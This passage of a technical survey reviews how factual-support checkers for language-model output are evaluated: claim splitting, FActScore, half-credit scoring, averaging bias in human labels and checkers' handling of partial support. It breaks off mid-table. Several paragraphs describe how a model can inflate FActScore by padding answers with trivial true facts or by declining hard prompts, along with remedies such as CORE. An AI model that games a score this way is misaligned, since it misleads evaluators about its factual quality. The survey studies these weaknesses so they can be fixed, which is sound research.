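Gunjal and Durrett measured the effect on 726 subclaims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a page about the right person.

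| Version of the subclaim | Average words | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on unsupported subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Context added, restrictive prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Context added, simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Context added, "molecular" method | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |

All three ways of adding context helped, and the improvement was largest for unsupported subclaims. The checker still got most of those wrong, though.

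Adding context creates a different problem, because every added detail also needs support. Gunjal and Durrett give the example of "The album was released in 2018", which becomes a statement about the compilation album "Blackpink in Your Area". If the evidence confirms the date but doesn't call the album a compilation, a checker may reject the new version. The subclaim, which was supposed to contain one piece of information, is now only partially supported.

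To measure how often this happens, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generated articles that supported every fact in an answer except one. Under the restrictive prompt, 1.7% of rewritten subclaims lost support because of unnecessary details, compared with 9.6% under the simple prompt. They therefore recommend "molecular facts", which contain enough context to have only one meaning and as little else as possible. Formally, among rewordings that identify the right meaning, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support.

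Revising bad splits can repair some of the damage they cause. Hu and colleagues had a language model check a split for errors such as omissions, vague references and needless repetition, and then revise it. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised balanced accuracy on FELM from 57.9% to 67.0% for the FActScore prompt, slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit answers.

### FActScore and its assumptions

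FActScore takes the arithmetic mean of yes/no verdicts, so it is simply the share of facts that have support. For a response *y* that contains the set of facts *A*(*y*),

*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A*(*y*) that the source supports) / (number of facts in *A*(*y*))

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues had annotators check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

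The formula assumes that every verdict is beyond dispute, that every fact matters equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies nearly meet the first assumption. On the 10% of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 96% of the facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. The second is harder to defend, because an invented criminal conviction counts the same as a wrong middle name.

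The scores also depend on the treatment of facts unrelated to the subject, which annotators labelled "irrelevant". Judging by the published label shares, these count against a model just as unsupported facts do. If irrelevant facts were excluded, PerplexityAI's score would be about 85%, ChatGPT's 65% and InstructGPT's 49%. PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT would grow from 13 points to 21, because PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results.

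FActScore measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining difficult requests. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT declined 0.5%. A checker would have to split the reference source into parts, rather than the biography, to measure what the biography leaves out.

Min and colleagues also automated the score, and their results show that an average can be accurate even if the individual verdicts aren't. ChatGPT was better at checking single facts than a smaller model based on LLaMA, but it erred mostly by accepting unsupported facts. When ChatGPT checked biographies it had written, it estimated a score of 65.1%. The LLaMA model, combined with a second test of each fact, estimated 58.7% for the same biographies, close to the human figure of 58.3%.

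### The choice of splitter

FActScore's denominator is the number of facts, which depends on the splitter. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." One split has two subclaims, that he was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic. Another has four, one for his nationality and one for each of his three occupations. If the source describes him as an English mathematician and philosopher, the sentence scores 0% with the first split and 50% with the second.

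Wanner and colleagues found that splitters also differ widely on real texts. They applied several methods to the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, and counted the subclaims that followed from the original sentences. The WiCE prompt produced 20.0 such subclaims per biography and the FActScore prompt about 32. The method that produced the most, 42.3, used examples based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which each subclaim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The same biographies received different FActScores depending on the splitter.

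They treat a higher subclaim count as a sign of a better split, because it suggests that the subclaims are small and cover the whole sentence. But repeating a subclaim in different words also raises the count, and in Hu and colleagues' tests the prompt that produced the most subclaims usually gave the worst results. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) finds that the best subclaim size depends on the checker.

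People don't provide a fixed standard either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 cases and fewer in 18. The differences can be much larger in specialised text. In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes, and some models produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. More facts didn't mean better coverage, since smaller models often left out important clinical details or invented some.

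Splitting errors can have little effect on an average. In *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, the researchers found faults in 11 of the 120 splits they examined. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across the whole sample. Users who compare systems with the same splitter can probably ignore errors of this size, but the errors matter more to someone checking a single answer. Comparing scores from two different splitters remains risky.

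### Padding with easy facts

FActScore weights every fact equally, so a model can raise its score by adding facts that are obviously true. Suppose the source supports 5 of the 10 facts in a biography. If the model adds 20 statements such as "she is a person", 25 of 30 facts have support and the score rises from 50% to 83%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *CORE* that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements easily scored over 80% without giving substantial information.

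Their remedy, CORE, selects the subclaims that count towards the score. It gives subclaim *i* a weight *w*ᵢ and sets *x*ᵢ to 1 if it keeps the subclaim and 0 if it drops it, so as to

maximise Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 whenever one of subclaims *i* and *j* entails the other

The condition excludes repetition, because CORE can't keep both of two subclaims that say the same thing. A further condition limits how many of the selected subclaims may fail to follow from the original text. The weight measures how surprising a subclaim is to someone who knows only trivial facts about the subject:

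*w*ᵢ = −log P(subclaim *i* | trivial facts)

A subclaim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0 (using natural logarithms). CORE can also drop subclaims that the trivial facts already entail. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, padding made poor biographies score higher than good ones under ordinary scoring, but not under CORE.

Another correction rewards longer answers. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines precision, P, the share of claims that are supported, with a recall term, R = min(1, |C|/K), into a final score of 2PR/(P + R). Here |C| is the number of verifiable claims in the answer and K is the median number across models' answers. If K is 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.25, so it scores 0.40. This discourages very short answers but not padding, since adding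 15 trivial supported claims would raise the score to 1.

Splitting also takes time. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and web searches, and roughly 100 seconds, for a typical response of 14 sentences. Their model splits and checks the whole response in one call. It is 6.6 times as fast, and its scores correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's.

### Half credit for partial support

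A scorer can avoid splitting sentences into parts by giving each whole sentence one of the three support labels, but then has to decide how much partial support should count. In the TREC competition, Thakur and colleagues gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. They calculated weighted precision by dividing the total weight by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall by dividing it by the number of sentences.

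In their example, an answer has three sentences. The passage cited for the first partially supports it, the passage cited for the second fully supports it, and the third has no citation.

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

A missing citation lowers recall but not precision. TREC judged only the first citation in each sentence, so the two scores are equal if every sentence has a citation.

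Any half-credit score is the average of the strict and lenient rates. Suppose that *F* sentences have full support, *P* have partial support and the total is *T*. The strict rate is *F*/*T* and the lenient rate is (*F* + *P*)/*T*, so

½ [*F*/*T* + (*F* + *P*)/*T*] = (2*F* + *P*) / 2*T* = (*F* + ½*P*) / *T*

which is the half-credit score. It therefore contains no information that the two rates don't. The share of partial support is the lenient rate minus the strict rate, but no one can recover it from the half-credit score alone.

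The TREC labels show what the average conceals. These rates are for the pairs that assessors labelled from scratch:

| Judge | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Half-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 40.8% | 65.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 82.0% | 64.1% |

GPT-4o's half-credit score is 11 points higher than the assessors'. Most of this gap comes from disagreement about whether sentences had any support, where the rates differ by 17 points. The strict rates differ by only 5 points.

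Two very different systems can also have exactly the same half-credit score. Suppose each writes 100 sentences:

| System | Full | Partial | None | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Half-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 4 | 48 | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| B | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

An editor could keep about half of system A's sentences and delete most of the rest. Nearly all of system B's sentences would need correction, but few would need to be deleted.

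The tie depends on the weight of 0.5. For any weight *w*, the score is (1 − *w*) times the strict rate plus *w* times the lenient rate. With a weight of 0.25, system A wins by 49% to 30%, and with 0.75, system B wins by 70% to 51%. A weight of 0.5 treats two partially supported sentences as equal to one fully supported sentence and one unsupported one. It also gives a sentence with nine of its ten parts supported the same credit as a sentence with only one supported.

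WiCE allows a rough check on whether partially supported claims have about half their content supported, if claims with different labels have the same average number of subclaims. When partially supported subclaims get half credit, the average credit for the subclaims of a partially supported claim is 0.58. The average falls to 0.42 if those subclaims get no credit and rises to 0.67 if they get credit for the share of their words that has support. A weight of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of a partially supported claim's content has support in WiCE, though other texts could differ. The estimate doesn't measure how much that content is worth to a reader.

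### Citations that support a sentence together

Giving each citation half credit can be unfair when a sentence draws on several sources. In the cycling example from Liu and colleagues, the two cited pages would get only 0.5 each, although together they fully support the sentence.

Liu and colleagues use a different rule. A citation that gives partial support counts in full if the sentence's citations together support it completely and no single one does so alone. Otherwise it counts for nothing. If *T*_fs is the number of fully supporting citations, *T*_ps the number of partially supporting ones that meet this condition and *N* the number of all citations, then

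citation precision = (*T*_fs + *T*_ps) / *N*

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support when taken together. The cycling sentence therefore scores 100% on both.

Another of their examples has three statements. The first cites two pages that support it only together, the second cites a page that doesn't support it, and the third cites nothing. Citation precision is 2/3, because two of the three citations count, and citation recall is 1/3. TREC's method would use only the first page cited for each statement, giving a weighted precision of 0.25 and a weighted recall of 0.17.

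Liu and colleagues' rule is stricter than TREC's when a sentence has only one citation. Under their rule, the page cited for the Macquarie Island sentence gets no credit, because no second page supports the rest of the sentence. TREC would give it half credit. Liu and colleagues' rule also takes more work to apply, since annotators have to judge each page separately and then all of a sentence's pages together.

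## Whether human yes/no labels follow the all-parts rule

A checker combines verdicts on parts by a rule its designer chose, but annotators who give one yes/no label to a whole summary combine the parts in their heads. They might follow the all-parts rule and reject a summary because of one unsupported sentence, or they might accept it because most of it is right. Benchmark designers generally assume that annotators follow the all-parts rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption and concluded that human labels behave more like an average, which they call averaging bias. They found real errors in summaries labelled consistent, but their statistical test doesn't establish that averaging is the cause.

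### Comparing the minimum with the mean

The benchmarks provide one label per summary, so Zhang and colleagues used five open-weight LLM judges to label the sentences: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each judge read the source and one sentence at a time, and answered 1 if the source supported everything in the sentence and 0 otherwise. The minimum of a summary's answers follows the all-parts rule, while the mean gives partial credit. The researchers then calculated how strongly the minimum and the mean each correlated with the human labels.

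Suppose that a judge makes no mistakes and an annotator always applies the all-parts rule. The human label is then identical to the minimum, so their correlation is 1. The mean can't do as well, because it varies among the summaries that fail. If each of *M* sentences is supported with probability *p*, independently of the others, the correlation ρ between the label and the mean satisfies

ρ² = *M* *p*ᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᴹ⁻¹)

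The last of the denominator's *M* terms is *p*ᴹ⁻¹ and the others are larger, so ρ is below 1. With three sentences and *p* = 0.8, ρ is 0.89.

Judges make mistakes, and these affect the minimum more than the mean. A judge that mislabels 10% of sentences will wrongly flag at least one sentence in 57% of fully supported eight-sentence summaries. One false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but the mean only to 0.88. However, both correlations change gradually as the error rate rises, so for an annotator who follows the rule, the minimum still correlates better with the labels until the error rate reaches some threshold. If the mean does at least as well as the minimum with a judge whose error rate is below that threshold, the annotator can't have been following the rule.

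The threshold depends on *p* and on the lengths of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues estimated *p* and the judges' error rates from the 25 texts per benchmark they had labelled by hand. The threshold was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions). For DiverSumm and HaluEval, the minimum should win at any error rate below 50%. The judges' estimated error rates ranged from 10% to 29% of sentences, and each was below the threshold for its benchmark.

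### Results on four benchmarks

Each cell gives the correlation of the human label with the minimum, followed by its correlation with the mean.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
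| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean correlates better with the labels for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the remaining benchmarks. HaluEval has 20,000 summaries, so its correlations are precise to about ±0.01. Every benchmark except HaluEval has only 563 to 1,017 texts, and the margins of error there, ±0.06 to ±0.10, are larger than most of the differences in correlation.

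Zhang and colleagues argue that a small gap doesn't show the labels are sound. They simulated annotators who sometimes applied the all-parts rule and otherwise accepted any summary with at least half its sentences supported. Even with a perfect judge, the mean led by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of the labels came from the lenient rule. On DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels did.

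### Errors in summaries labelled consistent

The researchers also looked for errors directly. They called a summary suspicious if its benchmark label was positive but all five judges had flagged a sentence in it. An annotator then compared those sentences with the source.

| Benchmark | Positive summaries that were suspicious | Summaries reviewed | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
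| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 |

One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the source said the manager was six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were stray text, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant". An annotator who ignored that sentence may not have considered it part of the summary.

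The samples are small, so five out of ten on DiverSumm is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The researchers did the review themselves, and because they labeled only the flagged sentences, they knew which ones the judges had rejected. Zhang and colleagues describe the review as a diagnostic rather than their main evidence. It is still the most direct evidence that some positive labels break the all-parts rule, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

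### Subclaims within sentences

A yes/no label on one sentence can hide an error in the same way. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 4,903 sentences from TofuEval and 5,367 from MSumBench, two sets of summaries in which people had labelled each sentence. A language model split each sentence into about five subclaims, and the same five judges checked the subclaims.

The mean did better in all ten comparisons, by 0.11 to 0.16 on TofuEval and by 0.03 to 0.10 on MSumBench. All five judges rejected the same subclaim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had accepted, and in 9.8% of those from MSumBench. The researchers checked ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. One sentence gave a resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another described a vote as unanimous, although the source said only that "the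 ayes have it".

The judges were therefore wrong in more than half of the cases reviewed, even when all five agreed. The researchers measured judge error on sentences but don't give an error rate or threshold for subclaims, so the ten wins could come partly from bad splits and false alarms.

### Can judge error explain the result?

Zhang and colleagues use the threshold to answer the objection that judge error hurts the minimum more. The point estimates of the error rates are all below the threshold. The paper says the 95% confidence intervals are too, but its own table shows otherwise. On AggreFact-CNN, the upper ends of the intervals for the five judges run from 22% to 26%, all above the threshold of 17.5%. On AggreFact-Other, three of the five intervals extend past the threshold of 32.2%.

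In AggreFact-Other, the annotator marked 54% of the sampled sentences as unclear or as fragments, mostly because the program that split the texts had cut them badly. That left 28 sentences for estimating the judges' error rates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but the fragments also affect the correlations, because the judges had to label them too. The prompt told judges to reject a sentence when in doubt, and one rejected fragment makes the minimum 0.

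The theorem also assumes that a judge is equally likely to accept an unsupported sentence and to reject a supported one. This assumption probably matters little. For three independent sentences with *p* = 0.8, the threshold is about 15% if the two errors are equally likely, and about 14% if the judge sometimes rejects supported sentences but never accepts unsupported ones.

The assumption that sentences are independent matters much more, because support tends to cluster, as it does within WiCE claims. Suppose every summary has three sentences, two thirds of sentences are supported, the judge mislabels 15% of sentences, and the annotator applies the all-parts rule perfectly. In the clustered case below, 45% of summaries have three supported sentences, 25% have two, 15% have one and 15% have none.

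| Sentences | Summaries with mixed support | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Clustered | 40% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Clustering alone makes the mean outperform the minimum, even with an unbiased annotator. When most summaries are either all good or all bad, each extra sentence gives the judge another chance to get the same answer right, which helps the mean more than the minimum. Such clustering is plausible, because 40% of the HaluEval summaries that Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand were mixed. A judge error rate below 50% therefore doesn't guarantee that the minimum will do better on that benchmark.

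Zhang and colleagues partly address this with a third statistic, the maximum, which is 1 if the judge accepts any sentence. They argue that if each summary were all good or all bad, the maximum would do about as well as the mean, and that it generally does worse. But in the clustered example the maximum's correlation is only 0.32, so a low correlation doesn't rule out that much clustering. On AggreFact-Other, the maximum beats the mean for two of the five judges.

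### Where the labels came from

The test is meant to show how people judge whole summaries, but many of the labels didn't come from people judging summaries. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which has the clearest result, is the extreme case. Its summarisation part was built automatically, by counting existing reference summaries of news articles as correct and having ChatGPT write a false version of each. People annotated only a separate set of 5,000 answers to general queries. The HaluEval correlations therefore can't show that annotators average across a summary's parts.

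In the other benchmarks, people often marked errors in parts of a text, and a fixed rule converted those marks into the overall label. RAGTruth supplies 224 of the 644 texts in AggreFact-Other, and its annotators highlighted the exact words that lacked support (*RAGTruth*, 2024). CLIFF, another dataset with highlighted errors, supplies 300 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN. For just over half of DiverSumm, the original annotators recorded the percentage of sentences that were consistent.

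Annotators rated whole summaries in SummEval, which supplies 399 of the AggreFact-CNN summaries, and in two sources that supply 180 of the DiverSumm summaries, but they used a scale from 1 to 5. Very few of the labels come from a person giving a yes/no verdict on a whole summary. The TofuEval and MSumBench sentences suit the question better because people judged each sentence directly.

### Averaging or overlooking

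Annotators who highlight errors can't average them away, but they can miss them. The theorem doesn't distinguish averaging from missed errors, because it assumes that annotators who follow the rule notice every error. Suppose annotators reject every summary in which they notice an unsupported sentence, but notice only half of such sentences. With a perfect judge and three independent sentences, each supported with probability *p* = 0.8, their labels correlate at 0.63 with the mean and 0.62 with the minimum. The test would indicate averaging bias even though these annotators never knowingly accept an error.

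People overlook errors often enough to matter. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three freelancers label every sentence in 96 summaries of short stories. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence, so nobody had to judge a summary as a whole. 63.5% of the summaries were consistent by this standard. The researchers then also counted errors they had found themselves and errors that GPT-4 had suggested and other freelancers had confirmed. The share of consistent summaries fell to 37.5%, so about 25 of the 61 that had passed contained an error the first group had missed.

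Four freelancers from the same platform also gave each whole summary a yes/no label, and 64% of the summaries passed. If people were much more lenient towards whole summaries, clearly more than 63.5% should have passed. The comparison is rough, because a whole summary failed if two of the four freelancers rejected it. The choice of annotators made a much bigger difference. Workers on Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the same summaries, and the researchers passed 45%.

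Later corrections to RAGTruth also suggest that annotators missed errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a re-annotation that changed the labels of 1,546 responses. In 676 of them, the original annotators had highlighted nothing, but the re-annotation marks at least one error. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), Laban, Kryściński and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4 disagreed with AggreFact's labels and found that annotators had missed inconsistencies in more than 7% of samples.

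Labels can also be too strict. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rechecked human labels from 14 benchmarks where language models disagreed with those labels. Their AggreFact-CNN sample began with 47 supported and 47 unsupported summaries. After they corrected labels and removed ambiguous cases, it had 62 supported and 21 unsupported. At least 15 labels must have changed from unsupported to supported, the opposite of what averaging bias predicts. Because they sampled the two labels equally, wrongly rejected summaries make up a larger share of the sample than they would of a benchmark where most summaries are labeled supported.

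### Ranking checkers by agreement with the labels

A checker that finds the unsupported sentence is marked wrong when the human label is wrongly positive, whatever caused the error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement with human labels measures how well a checker imitates annotators, not how well it applies the all-parts rule. A lenient checker could score higher than a more accurate one. Models trained on such labels could also learn to accept long, mostly correct answers. The researchers didn't test either effect, but studies of corrected labels show that rankings can change.

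In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels they sampled from four of the datasets in *TRUE*. With corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models, and its AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. A DeBERTa-v3 model fell from second to eighth. It had been trained on examples from the same four datasets, so it may have learned their errors. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, the specialised checker MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine.

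Wrong labels can also make checkers look closer to human performance than they are. In *STORYSUMM*, the best automatic method had a balanced accuracy of 67.1% against the freelancers' sentence-based labels, and the researchers had 68.7%. Against the corrected labels, the method scored 65.3% and the researchers 85.8%. Part of this wider gap arises because the corrected labels include every error that the researchers had found.

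Comparisons between text generators may be less sensitive to the rating method. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared whole-summary ratings of 120 long summaries, including some ratings from an earlier study, with new clause-by-clause judgements of the same summaries. Whole-summary ratings varied more between annotators, with an average standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100, compared with 7.8 for averaged clause judgements. Both methods ranked the summarisers in the same order. But the clause scores were means, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same under the all-parts rule.

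Studies that rank checkers often treat the labels as correct. *Verify with Caution* (2025) explicitly assumes, in its analysis of LLM-AggreFact, that the human labels are highly accurate and have little ambiguity. A small lead on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one checker is better at finding unsupported content, particularly if the two checkers differ in strictness. Rechecking the cases where they disagree would show whether the stricter checker was raising false alarms or finding errors the annotators missed.

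## How well automatic checkers recognise partial support

A checker can do well on yes/no labels without being able to tell partial support from no support, because both usually count as "not supported". In tests with three labels, checkers commonly separate full support from no support fairly well but are worse at telling partial support from either. How much worse depends on the checker's design and training, and on how the researchers define partial support.

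### Three labels tested in pairs

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 study supplied the Macquarie Island example, compared seven existing checkers and two versions of a GPT-3.5 prompt on the citations from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines. Each of the seven checkers returns a single number rather than one of the three labels, so the researchers ran three tests with two labels each: full against no support, full against partial, and partial against none. The table gives the AUROC for most of the checkers as a percentage.

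| Checker | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS (NLI) | 92.6 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| AlignScore (NLI) | 90.8 | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| SummaC-Conv (NLI) | 85.0 | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| BERTScore (similarity) | 91.6 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| BARTScore (similarity) | 87.4 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-3.5, scores of 0, 1 or 2 | 57.8 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| GPT-3.5, any score from 0 to 1 | 54.8 | 54.1 | 51.6 |

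AutoAIS, the best NLI model, scores 10 points lower at distinguishing full support from partial support than at distinguishing full support from none, and 19 points lower at distinguishing partial support from none. The second drop is larger for all the NLI models, which fits their training. An NLI model learns to estimate the probability that the evidence entails the whole claim, and that probability should be low whether one part lacks support or all of them do. For example, AutoAIS gave a score of 0.0004 to a statement that love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership, which had a human label of partial support. That score is defensible as an estimate of entailment, but it's useless for detecting that half the sentence has support.

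BERTScore did better than AutoAIS on partial against no support, by almost 5 points, although it wasn't designed to detect entailment. It represents every token as a vector, finds the most similar token in the evidence for each token in the claim, and averages the similarities. For a claim with tokens *c*₁ to *c*ₘ and evidence with tokens *e*ⱼ,

BERTScore = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ similarity(*c*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)

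BERTScore averages over very small parts of the text, so a claim with half its content in the source should score higher than one with none. That probably explains the result, though the study didn't test this explanation. One wrong word in a long sentence also changes an average very little, and BERTScore was 6 points worse than AutoAIS at telling full support from partial.

GPT-3.5 was close to guessing on all three pairs, and the model was only part of the problem. In *MiniCheck*, also from 2024, GPT-3.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 65.2% on yes/no labels from the same audit, and GPT-4 reached only 67.6%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that asking GPT-3.5 for a graded score didn't help it. LLM judges have improved a great deal since, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

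The labels in the 2024 test are also approximate. Liu and colleagues' annotators had labelled whole web pages, often thousands of words long, but most of the checkers could read only 512 tokens, so Zhang and colleagues cut the pages into chunks of at most 150 words. They used Jaccard similarity (the number of words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either) to look for the chunks that contained the sentences annotators had copied as evidence. They then gave each matching chunk its page's label.

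This can produce wrong labels when the evidence is scattered. If one chunk supports the first half of a statement and another supports the second half, both are labelled as full support. A checker that correctly gives them middling scores loses credit. The test may therefore understate how well the better checkers separate full from partial support.

*A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the study, tested how well the checkers ranked chunks, with full support first and partial support second. This test had a different winner. On a measure that equals 1 for a perfect order, BARTScore scored 0.878 for the top five chunks, BERTScore 0.865 and AutoAIS 0.846. The researchers suggest that NLI models are more sensitive to irrelevant text than similarity measures are. The similarity measures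 were better for finding a source to cite, although AutoAIS was better at judging a source already found.

### Why one score makes a poor three-way label

A designer could try to get three labels out of a single score by choosing two cut-offs. AutoAIS's results allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. Suppose that, on some suitable scale, the scores for each label follow a bell curve, and that the three curves have the same width. If two curves are *d* standard deviations apart, then

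AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For AutoAIS, this puts full and no support 2.05 apart, full and partial 1.31 apart, and partial and none 0.90 apart. The two shorter distances add up to 2.21, close to the longest, so partial support does lie between the other labels on a single scale.

The curves overlap. If each cut-off were half-way between neighbouring curves, the checker would recognise about 73% of fully supported claims, 66% of unsupported claims and 40% of partially supported claims. Random guessing among the three labels would get 33% of each right.

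Partial support is also harder to recognise because it is rare. Only 11.4% of the citations in Liu and colleagues' data have it. With that mix of labels and the same curves, a checker that always assigned the most probable label would never assign partial support, since one of the other two labels is more likely at every score. Its overall accuracy could still be high. A checker that never used the partial label but made no other mistakes would label 88.6% of these citations correctly.

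Real scores make partial support even harder to pick out than the bell curves suggest. *MiniCheck* notes that most checkers return scores near the ends of their range, so small changes to the cut-off have little effect. This helps with yes/no labels but leaves few claims in the middle for a partial label.

### What checkers learn from their training data

Many dedicated checkers learn from two labels. The training data for *MiniCheck* show what this does to partial support, because its designers deliberately produced claims with one missing part. They started from Wikipedia claims and proceeded in four steps:

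1. GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts.
2. GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact, which supported the fact only in combination.
3. GPT-4 wrote a document containing all of these sentences, and the claim and document became a supported example.
4. GPT-4 wrote another document with one sentence left out, and this became an unsupported example if a check confirmed that the fact had lost its support.

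One claim was that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. A supporting document says the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled its capacity. Another document mentions the old capacity but not the renovation. It still supports the part about the caravan, so the claim is partially supported under the parts definition, but its training label is "unsupported".

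The designers also combined the facts of each claim in every possible way to make shorter claims. A claim with *n* facts yields 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, of which 2ⁿ⁻¹ contain the fact that lost its support. All but one of these also contain a fact that the document still supports. With three facts, four of the seven combinations are labelled unsupported, although three of those four are partially supported. The procedure produces the information needed for a third label, but it groups the partially supported claims with the wholly unsupported one.

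The artificial examples worked as training for the strict cut. MiniCheck's largest model had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 59.9% for the same model trained without the 14,000 artificial examples. This was close to GPT-4's 75.3% at about a four-hundredth of the cost. When three of the researchers checked labels, they found 80% correct for the method described above and 78% for a second method that began with news articles. A model trained this way also learns to give a nearly supported claim the same low score as an invented one, so there is no reason to expect its scores to separate the two.

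Kamoi and colleagues trained models on WiCE's three labels but scored them on two, counting partial support as unsupported. Further training on WiCE raised the ANLI-trained T5-3B's F1 on whole claims from 64.3 to 72.1, and its accuracy from 75.1% to 79.1%. These figures don't show how often the model recognised partial support, or whether training with the third label helped. Testing whether it helped would require a second model trained on the same claims with only two labels.

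The partial label did have one use in their experiments. To find the sentences in a cited article that bear on a claim, Kamoi and colleagues ranked each sentence by

P(supported) + 0.5 × P(partially supported)

This makes sense for a search, since a sentence that confirms half of a claim is still evidence for it. The model trained on both datasets found the right sentences for whole claims with an F1 of 62.0, compared with 24.8 before training on WiCE. A version trained on WiCE alone, which was also given the text around each sentence, reached 67.4, and people reached 90.9. The checker also labelled claims better when it was given the correct evidence sentences. Its F1 on claims rose to 78.0, still below the human score of 83.3.

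### Judges that split the answer or the reference

An LLM judge can return three labels directly, with no cut-offs. Zhang's 2026 comparison, which defines partial support by omission, tested four ways of prompting such a judge. Each used a single call to the model:

- Splitting the answer: the judge lists the claims in the answer and checks each against the reference.
- Splitting the reference: the judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each one.
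- Splitting both: the judge makes and checks both lists.
- A holistic rubric: the judge considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without making a list.

The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question, a copy of the reference and a worse answer. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the worse answer was wrong and was labelled unsupported. For ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and need several answers, and QAMPARI, whose questions have lists of answers, the worse answer gave only the first half of the correct answers and was labelled partially supported. The next table gives the accuracy of three judges, in per cent.

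| Dataset and method | Opus-4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, split answer | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| TruthfulQA, holistic | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 |
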